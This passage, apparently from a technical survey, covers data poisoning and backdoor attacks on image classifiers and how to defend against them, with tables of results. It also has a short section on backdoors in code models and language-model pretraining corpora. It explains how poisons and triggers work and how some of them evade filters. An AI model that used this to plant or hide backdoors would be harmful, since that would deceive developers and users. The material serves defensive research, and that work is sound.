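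Image size also matters because a network that shrinks its input shrinks the trigger too, and may seem more resistant for that reason. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, the hidden trigger succeeded in 20% of trials with a 3-by-3-pixel patch and 69% with an 8-by-8-pixel patch. A very large patch can make a network seem less resistant, because it can hide the object and cause even a clean network to misclassify the image. Testing the clean networks on triggered images reveals such errors.

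Finally, the developer's own data may already contain poison or natural shortcuts, which would affect the supposedly clean runs too.

### When the more sensitive model is the better choice

A less accurate model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, while a backdoor causes harm only if someone has poisoned the training data and uses the trigger. ViT-Base's clean accuracy was 4.3 points higher than ResMLP's, but its BadNets success rate was also 42.6 points higher. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, ResMLP would be the better choice only if more than about 9% of inputs carried a working trigger. If a triggered error were 100 times as harmful, the threshold would be about 0.1%. Both thresholds assume that someone has poisoned the data, so the developer must also allow for the chance that nobody has.

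The more accurate model is also the better choice if the curves separate only at poison counts that no outsider could realistically reach. If a single triggered error would be a disaster, ResMLP's 27.0% is unacceptable too, and switching architectures can't replace controlling the data.

A defence can reverse which of two architectures is more vulnerable. Subramanya and colleagues covered the part of each test image that a heatmap marked as most important. This cut the hidden trigger's success on the transformer ViT-Base from 61.4% to 16.4% and lowered the model's clean accuracy from 79.04% to 76.94%. On ResNet-18, the trigger's success hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 66.67% to 55.37%.

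This advantage applies mainly to patches. The defence lowered WaNet's success on ViT-Base only from 41.8% to 36.0%, and it worked best when the covered area was the same size as the trigger, a size the defender won't usually know. Karayalçin and colleagues also report that many defences designed for convolutional networks work much less well on vision transformers. A developer should therefore compare the candidate architectures with the planned defences in place.

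## Checking a dataset before training

Holding back part of the labelled data to test a classifier can't reveal a shortcut planted throughout the dataset, because the held-back images carry it too. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise error-minimising noise, it classified 99.99% of the held-back poisoned images correctly but only 10.02% of clean ones, about the same as guessing. With four other poisons, accuracy was at least 99.98% on poisoned images and at most 15.27% on clean ones.

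Clean test images from an independent source would expose the problem. A developer without them can still check the dataset itself for signs of poisoning, because a planted pattern is usually easier to learn than the content of photographs.

### Training a model that should fail

Zhu and colleagues' first test takes four steps:

1. Choose a linear classifier, or a two-layer network whose hidden layer is as wide as the input.
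2. Train it on the whole dataset.
3. Measure its accuracy on those same training images.
4. Suspect poison if the accuracy is above a bound, such as 70%.

Fitting a linear classifier to a dataset tests whether a simple rule links the images to their labels. The test uses accuracy on the training data, though this is normally a poor measure of a model. On clean data, the accuracy is 46.53% for CIFAR-10, 31.71% for CIFAR-100 and 49.38% for TinyImageNet. Many poisons push it close to 100% because they make the altered images almost linearly separable.

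The two-layer network is meant to catch poisons that a linear model can't fit. It also helps when training includes random cropping and flipping, which can worsen the linear model's fit. A three-layer network is too flexible for this test because it also fits clean data well.

### Shifting the brightness

The other test trains a ResNet-18, a network that can recognise photographs, on damaged photographs. The developer splits the dataset in two, adds the same constant to every pixel value in one part, trains the network on that part and measures its accuracy on the other. Again, an accuracy above 70% suggests that the dataset is poisoned.

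Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Zhu and colleagues add or subtract 0.5, about 16 times the usual perturbation budget. Values that would go past 0 or 1 apparently stop there, so adding 0.5 erases all detail in the brighter half of the range. The network can still learn most planted patterns. A smaller shift would do too little damage. With a shift of 0.2, the network scored 75.69% on clean CIFAR-10, which would count as a false alarm.

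The table gives both tests' scores (%) on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Linear | Two-layer | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53 | 57.33 | 49.08 | 42.12 |
| Class-wise random noise | 100.0 | 99.13 | 100.0 | 99.84 |
| 16 coloured squares per class (Region-16) | 99.87 | 99.98 | 99.98 | 99.64 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 99.99 | 99.77 | 97.85 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 100.0 | 99.66 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
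| Adversarial examples | 82.48 | 97.52 | 99.96 | 99.20 |
| NTGA | 97.39 | 99.13 | 90.82 | 95.26 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.94 | 99.78 | 98.66 | 85.13 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 78.49 | 99.41 | 99.10 | 99.40 |
| Autoregressive noise | 46.96 | 96.75 | 90.96 | 99.98 |
| Inducing noise, another robust poison | 53.37 | 98.94 | 86.25 | 75.48 |
| CP, aimed at models that learn without labels | 47.49 | 56.87 | 81.31 | 78.28 |
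| CUDA, which filters all images of a class alike | 97.89 | 80.40 | 13.62 | 25.08 |

The linear classifier misses autoregressive noise, inducing noise and CP. The two-layer network misses only CP, and the brightness test misses only CUDA at either shift. Zhu and colleagues write that the two-layer network and the −0.5 shift each detect every poison, but their fuller results contradict this. A developer should run both the two-layer network and the brightness test, because together they detect every poison in the table.

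On two other datasets, Zhu and colleagues tried six of these poisons.

| Dataset | Test | Clean score (%) | Lowest poisoned score (%) | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Linear | 31.71 | 37.41 | 2 of 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two-layer | 26.52 | 83.34 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shift of −0.5 | 42.15 | 97.56 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shift of +0.5 | 29.02 | 76.00 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Linear | 49.38 | 63.89 | 1 of 6 |
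| TinyImageNet | Two-layer | 7.24 | 97.21 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Shift of −0.5 | 30.63 | 94.36 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Shift of +0.5 | 20.28 | 68.59 | 1 of 6 |

### Missed poison and false alarms

Strong augmentation can hide the signal, so a developer should run the test without it, even if the final training will use it. When Zhu and colleagues randomly cropped, resized, flipped and recoloured the CIFAR-10 images, the two-layer network scored almost the same on sample-wise error-minimising noise (27.28%) as on clean data (27.41%), although it still scored higher on Region-16 (35.20%).

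Both tests also become less sensitive when only some images are poisoned. With the −0.5 shift, all five poisons in one experiment scored above 70% when they covered 60% of CIFAR-10. When they covered 20%, four of the five scored between 51.52% and 57.90%, not far above the score for clean data. Availability poison does little harm when it is spread across the classes at that level, but concentrating it on one class can ruin a network's accuracy on that class while altering only a tenth of the dataset. The simple model's accuracy on each class might reveal such an attack, though Zhu and colleagues score only whole datasets.

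None of the tests gave a false alarm at the 70% bound, but they were run on only three clean datasets, all hard for a simple model. A linear classifier can label roughly nine in ten handwritten digits correctly, so the test would flag a clean set of digits. With the bound lowered to 50%, the two-layer network would catch every poison Zhu and colleagues tried, but it would also flag clean CIFAR-10.

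High resolution can cause false alarms too. A linear classifier can generally fit any labels if each image has at least as many values as there are images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, more than the number of training images in a typical 100-class subset of ImageNet. The developer could shrink the images first, but this might blur away a fine pattern. Running the same test on trusted data of the same kind, size and resolution gives a better bound than 70%.

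No threshold on a whole-dataset score will help detect backdoors. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images carry a trigger and a linear classifier fits all of them. Its score would rise from 46.53% to about 47.06%, which is less than the differences between published scores for clean CIFAR-10.

### Spectral signatures

Filters for backdoors score individual examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for images that a network represents differently from others with the same label:

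1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the features that a late layer computes for every image, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction *v* in which these centred features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((features − class average) · *v*)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train a new network.

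The filter requires a full training run, after which the developer discards the network. Tran and colleagues also tried applying the filter directly to the pixels, but the signal was too weak.

For example, a class might have ten images, two of them poisoned, and the network might compute two features for each image. Four clean images have a first feature of 1, and the other four have a first feature of 3. In each group of four, the second feature takes the values 2, 1, −1 and −2 across the images. Both poisoned images have the features (12, 0).

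The average of the first feature is (4 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 12) / 10 = 4, and the average of the second is 0. The squared distances from the average add up to 168 for the first feature and 20 for the second. The two features are uncorrelated and the first varies more, so *v* points along the first.

| Images | First feature | Distance from average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean | 1 | −3 | 9 |
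| Four clean | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Two poisoned | 12 | 8 | 64 |

A developer who expects two poisoned images removes three, which eliminates both and costs one clean image.

Suppose the poisoned images have the features (4, 0) instead. The squared distances for the first feature then add up to only 14.4, so *v* points along the second feature. The poisoned images score 0, the lowest in the class, so the filter removes three clean images.

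Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if

(distance between the groups' average features)² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² limits how much each group varies in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, a distance of 7.7σ is enough. At 1%, the required distance is 24.5σ. The filter may work at shorter distances, but fewer poisoned images are harder to find.

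Their experiments show the same tendency. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In one attack that altered a single pixel, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images but only 7 of 500. Yet in all 16 runs of their main comparison, retraining after filtering brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The remaining poisoned images were apparently too few to plant the backdoor again.

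A developer doesn't know which class an attacker chose, so the filter must remove images from every class. If the developer expects at most 250 poisoned images, the filter discards 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies this method in federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data. It flags examples whose unsquared score is far above the average. But the sign of *v* is arbitrary, so the poisoned images in the first example could equally have a distance of −8. A filter that flags only high values would then miss them, so it needs a rule for choosing the sign.

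### Later tests of the filters

Spectral signatures worked poorly against the hidden-trigger attack described earlier. In 2019, Saha and colleagues applied the filter to the class that contained their 100 poisoned images and set it to flag 135 images. For most class pairs, it flagged none of the poisoned images, although a random choice of 135 would have included about 15. This can happen when the direction of greatest variation is unrelated to the poison, as in the second version of the numerical example.

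Activation clustering uses the same kind of features but splits each class into two groups of similar images. It flags a group that is unusually small or clearly separate from the other.

Another type of filter relies on networks learning planted patterns early in training, so it trains a network for a few epochs and flags the examples whose loss has fallen fastest. This should work for triggers that the network learns quickly, but the loss also falls fast on easy clean images. A brief search found no detection rates to compare with those of the other filters.

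*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared several filters on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy (%) on test images with the trigger. Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary images was about 86–87%, so a score near that level means the backdoor is gone. Self-paced filtering looks for examples that don't help the network classify the rest of the data. The last column shows the researchers' own method.

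| Poison and its share of the data | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Self-paced filtering | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5%, set-up A | 19.90 | 19.68 | 30.99 | 86.15 | 85.06 |
| False labels, 5%, set-up A | 12.92 | 12.93 | 13.63 | 85.82 | 83.13 |
| False labels, 1.5%, set-up B | 49.57 | 48.85 | 78.22 | 85.57 | 84.11 |
| False labels, 5%, set-up B | 10.67 | 10.82 | 13.33 | 85.18 | 83.72 |
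| Clean labels, 1.5% | 75.58 | 82.83 | 85.41 | 85.89 | 83.72 |
| Clean labels, 5% | 41.89 | 51.05 | 85.60 | 86.11 | 84.79 |
| Simpler clean-label attack, 5% | 71.68 | 73.28 | 82.70 | 82.31 | 84.02 |
| Simpler clean-label attack, 10% | 52.08 | 56.78 | 71.93 | 71.27 | 84.66 |

Activation clustering had almost no effect on the four attacks with false labels. Spectral signatures failed against three of them, which conflicts with Tran and colleagues' results for the same kind of attack. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the filter, and they describe planting a trigger in images from the whole dataset, whereas Tran and colleagues always poisoned images from one class. Either difference might explain the conflict. A developer can't assume that a filter that worked in published tests will also work against a new attack.

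### A backdoor looks like any other feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can work on every attack, because nothing inherent distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images was more likely to classify other pictures as cats if they contained hats. Someone inspecting the data would find only correctly labelled cats, some wearing hats.

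A backdoor can exist without an attacker. If someone adds a tennis ball to a photograph of something else, a network trained on unaltered ImageNet may classify the photograph as a tennis ball. Similarly, adding antlers to an image may lead a network trained on CIFAR-10 to classify it as a deer.

As noted earlier, every filter therefore rests on some assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it.

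| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images have clearly different features | The attacker designs poison whose features blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a known shape | The attacker uses an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones | Correctly labelled poisoned images can help |
| Features too common for the attacker to fake are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy also depends on rare examples, so guarantees cover only small attacks |

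Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on the first assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be a network's average output on examples with some feature when *k* other training examples also have it. The output measures how strongly the network favours the example's label. The feature's strength is then

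*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of adding one more example.

A successful backdoor with *p* poisoned examples must raise the output from a low *g*(0) to a high *g*(*p*). Its average strength over those *p* steps is (*g*(*p*) − *g*(0))/*p*, so its strength must be large for at least one step. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a filter would not necessarily flag the planted one first.

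To estimate the strengths, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset and calculated how much each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly raised one another's outputs, and removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups.

The method failed at first for false labels at 5% in set-up A. With half the poisoned images present, the network had already fully learned the backdoor, so adding one more image had almost no effect and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. The theory guarantees a large strength at some *k*, but not at the *k* the researchers measured. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the strength became visible.

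Their filter brought accuracy on triggered images to at least 83.13% in all eight experiments. Self-paced filtering did better in six of them but fell to 71.27% in one, so the new filter's advantage is that it is more consistent. The new filter lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It also requires training 100,000 networks to check one dataset, which few developers could do.

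A flagged group may contain a natural shortcut, such as grass in photos of cows. This is a false alarm in a search for attackers, but a useful finding for someone who wants the classifier to recognize cows in other settings.

### Filters and vision transformers

The 2026 finding mentioned earlier, that defences designed for convolutional networks do worse on vision transformers, comes from BackdoorBench's results. Karayalçin and colleagues only cite it, but their own experiments hint at where filters might go wrong.

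They used known triggers to calculate the average difference that a trigger makes to a transformer's internal activity, which gives a single direction. Removing this direction from the weights cut the average attack success rate of 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Transformers thus represent triggers simply enough that a spectral filter could in principle detect them. For subtle triggers such as WaNet's, the direction reaches the part of the network that makes the classification at an earlier layer than it does for patches, so a developer who adapts a spectral filter to a transformer should probably try it on several layers.

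Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a check that needs only a trained transformer and no data. It measures how strongly the weights of the first few layers point directly towards each class, and flags the model if one class stands out by more than three standard deviations. The check takes about a minute and easily finds WaNet and BPP, an attack that subtly reduces an image's colours, but it doesn't find patch triggers. Attention-based filters for transformers work well only for patches.

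An older filter works better on transformers than on convolutional networks. Doan and colleagues (2022) repeatedly remove or shuffle random squares of an image and count how often the network's prediction changes. They flag an image if removing squares changes the prediction unusually often, which suggests a patch trigger, or if shuffling squares changes it unusually rarely, which suggests a trigger spread over the whole image. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images they caught, followed by the percentage of clean ones they wrongly flagged.

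| Network | BadNets patch, CIFAR-10 | Blended reflection, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90.08 / 0.52 | 90.90 / 12.30 |
| DeiT | 91.88 / 3.82 | 85.30 / 15.00 |
| VGG11 | 88.12 / 37.12 | 69.90 / 2.90 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.80 / 10.67 | 12.00 / 4.00 |
| BiT | 90.00 / 12.28 | 5.10 / 1.10 |

The transformers' advantage isn't universal. With the patch on TinyImageNet, the filter wrongly flagged about 35% of clean images even for ViT and DeiT.

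Doan and colleagues also cleaned poisoned training data without any trusted images. They trained a network on the data for 50 epochs, used it to filter the images, and retrained on those that remained. On TinyImageNet, this cut the patch attack's success rate to about 0.5% on ViT, DeiT, ResNet-18 and BiT. ViT lost 0.89 percentage points of clean accuracy, compared with 3.88 for ResNet-18 and 8.65 for BiT, because the filter discarded more clean images for the convolutional networks.

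### Text and code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models trained on program code. Every attack it tested could reach a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the training data poisoned, and ordinary evaluation could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model. As with images, the filter compares the features of examples that share a label.

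Text for pretraining a language model has no such labels, so a developer would have to group documents another way, such as by source. Poisoned documents can also be extremely rare. In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, 250 of them made up about 0.00016% of the tokens. If they were a similar share of the documents, Tran and colleagues' condition would require a distance of roughly 1,900σ between poisoned and clean text. A filter might succeed with a smaller distance, but the proof does not guarantee it.

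A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 test of a filter on a pretraining corpus of this size. Developers could search for rare phrases that recur in many documents and are followed by similar or nonsensical text. This should find a fixed trigger phrase like the one Souly and colleagues used. It would be much less useful against triggers that also occur in ordinary text, like the more effective one in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

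## Training methods that limit the harm

A developer who suspects poisoning but can't identify the poisoned examples can still change how the network trains. Most such methods disrupt one kind of pattern, so they fail against poisons that use another kind. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 19.58% to 83.02% when the poison is error-minimising noise, but leaves it at 11.08% when the poison is the one-pixel shortcut. Many methods also lower accuracy if used as a precaution on clean training data.

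### Faint noise and single pixels

*Adversarial training* alters every batch of images before the network learns from it. It looks for weights that

minimise Σ max ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where the maximum is over all changes *a*<sub>i</sub> within a chosen limit, the defence budget. In practice, the algorithm shifts each image several times in the direction that raises the current network's loss, then updates the weights to classify the shifted images correctly.

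If a poison changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 and the defence can shift each value by the same amount, the defence can cancel the poison completely. The poison pattern then no longer lowers the loss reliably, so the network has to use the image content. But the one-pixel shortcut can move a colour value across its full range, and a shift of 8/255 undoes only about 3% of that.

Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, has the opposite strengths, working better against a single planted pixel than against noise spread over the whole image. Cutout covers a random square of each image. At its usual size of 16 by 16 pixels, it hides any given pixel of a CIFAR-10 image at most a quarter of the time. When the planted pixel is hidden, the network can lower its loss only by using the image's content. Noise spread over the whole image stays visible in the uncovered part. RandAugment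 applies random operations such as rotating and recolouring, so the planted pixel no longer has a fixed position and colour.

In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with these methods and with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The table gives accuracy (%) on clean test images. The combined poison includes both the pixel and the error-minimising noise.

| Training method | One-pixel shortcut | Error-minimising noise | Combined poison | Clean data |
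|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.56 | 19.58 | 16.67 | 94.01 |
| Mixup | 33.13 | 38.18 | 23.23 | 94.75 |
| Cutout | 61.68 | 25.83 | 24.38 | 94.77 |
| RandAugment | 71.18 | 51.66 | 39.62 | 94.91 |
| RandAugment + Cutout | 79.70 | 36.26 | 33.85 | 94.86 |
| Adversarial training | 11.08 | 83.02 | 10.61 | 82.72 |
| Adversarial training + Mixup | 10.97 | 86.71 | 13.77 | 87.90 |
| Adversarial training + Cutout | 24.60 | 84.24 | 23.78 | 84.58 |
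| Adversarial training + RandAugment | 44.86 | 85.06 | 46.23 | 85.50 |

The combined poison works against both kinds of method because the network can use whichever pattern survives. Even adversarial training with RandAugment reaches only 46.23% accuracy, close to the 44.86% it reaches when the pixel is the only poison, so the pixel seems to be the remaining obstacle. RandAugment without adversarial training did much better on the pixel alone, at 71.18%. Adversarial training may push the network back towards the pixel shortcut, because adversarial shifts make the photograph's content harder to use but barely affect the pixel.

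Augmentation does not reduce accuracy on clean data here, but an attacker can weaken its protection by planting more pixels. With RandAugment, accuracy fell from 71.18% with one planted pixel to 46.45% with two and 33.51% with four, although more pixels are also easier to see.

### How large the defence budget must be

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues varied the defence budget against sample-wise error-minimising noise of 8/255. They used no augmentation, so their accuracies are lower than in other studies.

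| Defence budget | Accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.09 |
| 1/255 | 10.01 |
| 2/255 | 10.13 |
| 3/255 | 18.64 |
| 4/255 | 69.92 |
| 6/255 | 76.53 |
| 8/255 | 72.13 |
| 12/255 | 67.23 |

Budgets up to 2/255 had no effect. A budget half the size of the poison's recovered most of the lost accuracy, but budgets above 6/255 lowered accuracy again because the shifts also damage the content.

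An attacker can respond with a larger perturbation. Suppose class-wise noise of ±8/255 makes a dataset linearly separable. If the attacker uses ±16/255 and the defence budget is 8/255, at least ±8/255 of the pattern remains in every pixel value, so the shifted images are still separable. Zhu and colleagues prove the general case. They also prove that, for large enough images, a poison with four times the defence budget can survive. They say the failure at 2/255 confirms this second theorem, but CIFAR-10 images are far too small to meet its condition. For a dataset with as many images and classes as CIFAR-10, the theorem requires colour images of about 770 by 770 pixels.

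The defence budget may also explain why studies disagree about robust error-minimising noise, which is designed to withstand adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a defence budget of 8/255 and reached 87.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues used 4/255 and reached only 34.45%. Both teams trained a ResNet-18 against a poison of 8/255, but their training settings also differed in other ways.

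Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data by an amount that varies with the dataset and the settings. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' network lost 11.29 percentage points, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' lost 7.21. On CIFAR-100, the drop was 14.91 points. Adversarial training is also slow because it uses several shifts, each of which requires another pass through the network.

### Cheaper ways to disrupt the noise

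Zhu and colleagues reduce the computation by training only a small two-layer network adversarially. For each image, they then compute noise that raises this network's loss, add it once, and train a ResNet-18 on the noisy images with strong augmentation (random cropping, resizing, flipping and recolouring). Computing the noise this way is more than three times as fast as computing it with a ResNet-18. They compare their method with several others, including one that compresses images or turns them grey. The table gives accuracy (%) on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

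| Poison | No defence | Adversarial training | Compression or greyscale | Strong augmentation | Strong augmentation + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 coloured squares per class | 19.86 | 85.78 | 67.11 | 77.20 | 93.51 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 10.09 | 84.00 | 85.24 | 75.62 | 88.01 |
| NTGA | 11.23 | 84.19 | 85.64 | 78.48 | 89.00 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.18 | 85.25 | 85.11 | 75.81 | 80.20 |
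| Robust error-minimising noise | 25.30 | 81.06 | 83.84 | 79.21 | 79.28 |
| Adversarial examples | 7.19 | 84.75 | 84.36 | 56.96 | 61.19 |

The added noise works only with the augmentation. When the training data was poisoned with error-minimising noise, the added noise alone raised accuracy to only 10.72%. The combination beats adversarial training on three of the six poisons but is much weaker against adversarial examples. Adversarial examples contain features that networks also use to recognise real objects, so a method aimed at very simple patterns may leave those features largely intact.

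Compression works well against most of these poisons, but in Styborski and colleagues' tests it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 93.86% to 82.40%. It also failed against CUDA, which applies the same filter to every image in a class, and accuracy stayed at 21.94%.

### Removing the directions a linear model uses

*Orthogonal projection* tries to find the planted pattern and remove it before the main training begins. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed it in 2023:

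1. Fit a linear classifier to the pixel values of the suspect images. Its weights form a matrix *W* with one column per class.
2. Compute an orthonormal basis *Q* for the columns of *W*, which means perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space.
3. Replace each image *x* with *x* − *QQ*<sup>⊤</sup>*x*.
4. Train the network on the new images.

The product *Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*x* measures how far the image extends along each direction in *Q*, and the formula subtracts those components from the image. For example, if an image has only two values, (5, 2), and *Q* contains the single direction (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). After the projection, the linear classifier from step 1 gives every image the same scores. A CIFAR-10 image loses 10 of its 3,072 dimensions.

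The table compares a ResNet-18's accuracy (%) on clean CIFAR-10 test images after standard training, adversarial training and projection.

| Training data | Standard | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | 87.16 | 90.16 |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03 | 86.36 | 90.37 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49 | 85.56 | 89.98 |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 25.75 | 86.18 | 87.99 |
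| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 84.85 | 82.21 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56 | 85.64 | 65.17 |
| One pixel plus class-wise error-minimising noise | 20.11 | 12.22 | 39.43 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86 | 87.07 | 25.83 |
| Adversarial examples | 7.96 | 85.32 | 14.74 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77 | 84.09 | 13.03 |

Projection works best when all images of a class share a pattern, because the classifier's weights then closely resemble that pattern. With autoregressive noise, the weights resemble those learned from clean data, so projection removes some image content and leaves the noise in place.

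How well a linear classifier fits the poisoned images doesn't reliably predict whether projection will help. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests, the classifier fitted 100% of the images with sample-wise error-minimising noise but only 31.48% of those with NTGA, yet projection worked better against NTGA. Zhu and colleagues' linear model fitted 97.39% of their NTGA images, so the two teams may have used different versions of the poison.

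The accuracy lost to projection rises steeply with the number of classes. The loss was 4.21 points on clean CIFAR-10, but on clean CIFAR-100 projection lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%. A vision transformer lost 10.85 points on clean CIFAR-10 with projection, compared with 8.61 with adversarial training. When the CIFAR-100 images contained class-wise random noise, the ResNet-18's accuracy with projection was higher, at 51.23%, probably because the classifier used the noise instead of the content, so less of the content was lost. Projection is therefore better reserved for datasets that show signs of a class-wise pattern.

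Subtracting the average image of each class doesn't work. On one-pixel data, it left accuracy at 12.62%. Because the subtracted image differs by class, it also adds a new class-wise pattern that the network can learn as a shortcut.

### Learning from images before labels

*Self-supervised training* first teaches a network to represent images without using their labels. In contrastive learning, a common form, the algorithm makes two random variations of each photograph and trains the network to produce similar features for both and different features for other photographs. The developer then trains a classifier on those features. A pattern shared by all frog photographs doesn't help distinguish one from another, so the network is less likely to rely on it.

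Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, found that error-minimising noise cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 14.7% with supervised training, but by only 0.2 points with self-supervised training. They then designed perturbations meant to work against both kinds of training.

Styborski and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024, with seven poisons on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also introduced VESPR, which adds the contrastive loss to the ordinary classification loss and shifts one variation of each image in the direction that raises the classification loss. Because a classifier learns the planted pattern quickly, these shifts should mostly disrupt that pattern. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy (%) on clean test images.

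| Training data | Supervised | Adversarial training | Self-supervised | VESPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.66 | 69.76 | 70.96 | 74.84 |
| Adversarial examples | 8.18 | 42.88 | 41.80 | 48.68 |
| CP, aimed at self-supervised training | 57.46 | 48.76 | 14.80 | 54.40 |
| CUDA | 6.10 | 36.34 | 26.12 | 45.20 |
| Synthetic noise, 16/255 | 6.62 | 28.92 | 62.06 | 56.34 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 51.00 | 52.56 | 62.22 | 63.26 |
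| Robust error-minimising noise | 14.18 | 57.34 | 65.30 | 70.36 |
| Error-minimising noise | 6.32 | 43.26 | 50.02 | 49.34 |
| Average of the seven poisons | 21.41 | 44.29 | 46.05 | 55.37 |

Self-supervised training is also vulnerable to poisoning. CP reduced its accuracy to 14.80%, while ordinary supervised training still reached 57.46%. VESPR's lowest accuracy was 45.20%, and it lowered accuracy on clean data by only 2.82 points. When the researchers replaced VESPR's targeted shifts with random noise, its lowest accuracy fell to 24.02%, so the direction of the shifts matters. On CIFAR-10, VESPR's lowest accuracy was 80.31%, and it lowered accuracy on clean data by 4.51 points.

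The ImageNet scores make three of the poisons look more harmful than they are. The datasets with adversarial examples, CP and error-minimising noise had only 26,000 images, compared with 130,000 in the clean dataset, so some of the drop in score comes from having less data. Supervised training on one-pixel data scored 51.00%, far above the 9.68% that Wu and colleagues reported on a similar subset. Random cropping may explain the gap, because it moves the planted pixel or cuts it out.

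### Methods that need clean data or a clean start

Many poisoned networks are most accurate on clean images early in training, so stopping early can help. But the developer needs clean test images to know when to stop, because accuracy on poisoned held-out images stays high. Retraining the last layer also requires clean, labelled images, and a developer who has them may get better results by training a new network on them.

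Starting from a pretrained network limits the harm from some poisons, but not from BAIT, which Li, Xu and colleagues designed in 2026 to work on pretrained networks.

For language models, the closest equivalent is fine-tuning on examples that contradict the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues did in 2025. This requires the developer to know what the backdoor does, and developers usually don't.

### Covering, removing and shuffling patches

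The next methods leave the backdoor in place and try to stop its trigger from working. One is Subramanya and colleagues' heatmap defence, described earlier, which covers the most influential region of each test image. The table gives their 2024 results for the hidden-trigger attack on all six networks they tested.

| Network | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.40 → 16.40 | 79.04 → 76.94 |
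| PatchConv | 38.40 → 14.40 | 80.26 → 76.00 |
| CaiT | 81.60 → 31.00 | 81.72 → 74.20 |
| VGG16 | 55.00 → 49.00 | 71.59 → 58.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 41.80 → 42.60 | 66.67 → 55.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.80 → 37.20 | 73.94 → 63.53 |

The method helps the three networks with attention, because their heatmaps usually locate the trigger. On the other three, it mostly covers useful content. The researchers also trained ViT-Base with the most influential patches left out. The attack then succeeded 42.00% of the time without covering at test time and 8.00% of the time with it.

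Covering one region does little against WaNet. Using the heatmap to choose that region lowered the attack's success on ViT-Base by only 3.6 points more than choosing one at random.

The 2022 filter from Doan and colleagues can instead reject suspicious inputs while the network is in use. It removes squares of the image to expose patch triggers and shuffles them to expose triggers spread over the whole image. Setting its thresholds took fewer than 1,000 clean images.

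On traffic signs with ViT, the filter caught 94.89% of images with a patch trigger and wrongly flagged 1.22% of clean ones. When the trigger was a faint reflection blended into the whole image, it caught 84.10% and wrongly flagged 4.40% of clean images. It was less reliable against the reflection on CIFAR-10 with DeiT, where it caught only 66.80% and wrongly flagged 18.50% of clean images.

A developer who knows the trigger can instead remove the backdoor from the network. In 2026, Karayalçin and colleagues did this for vision transformers by deleting one direction from the weights.

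### Votes from separately trained models

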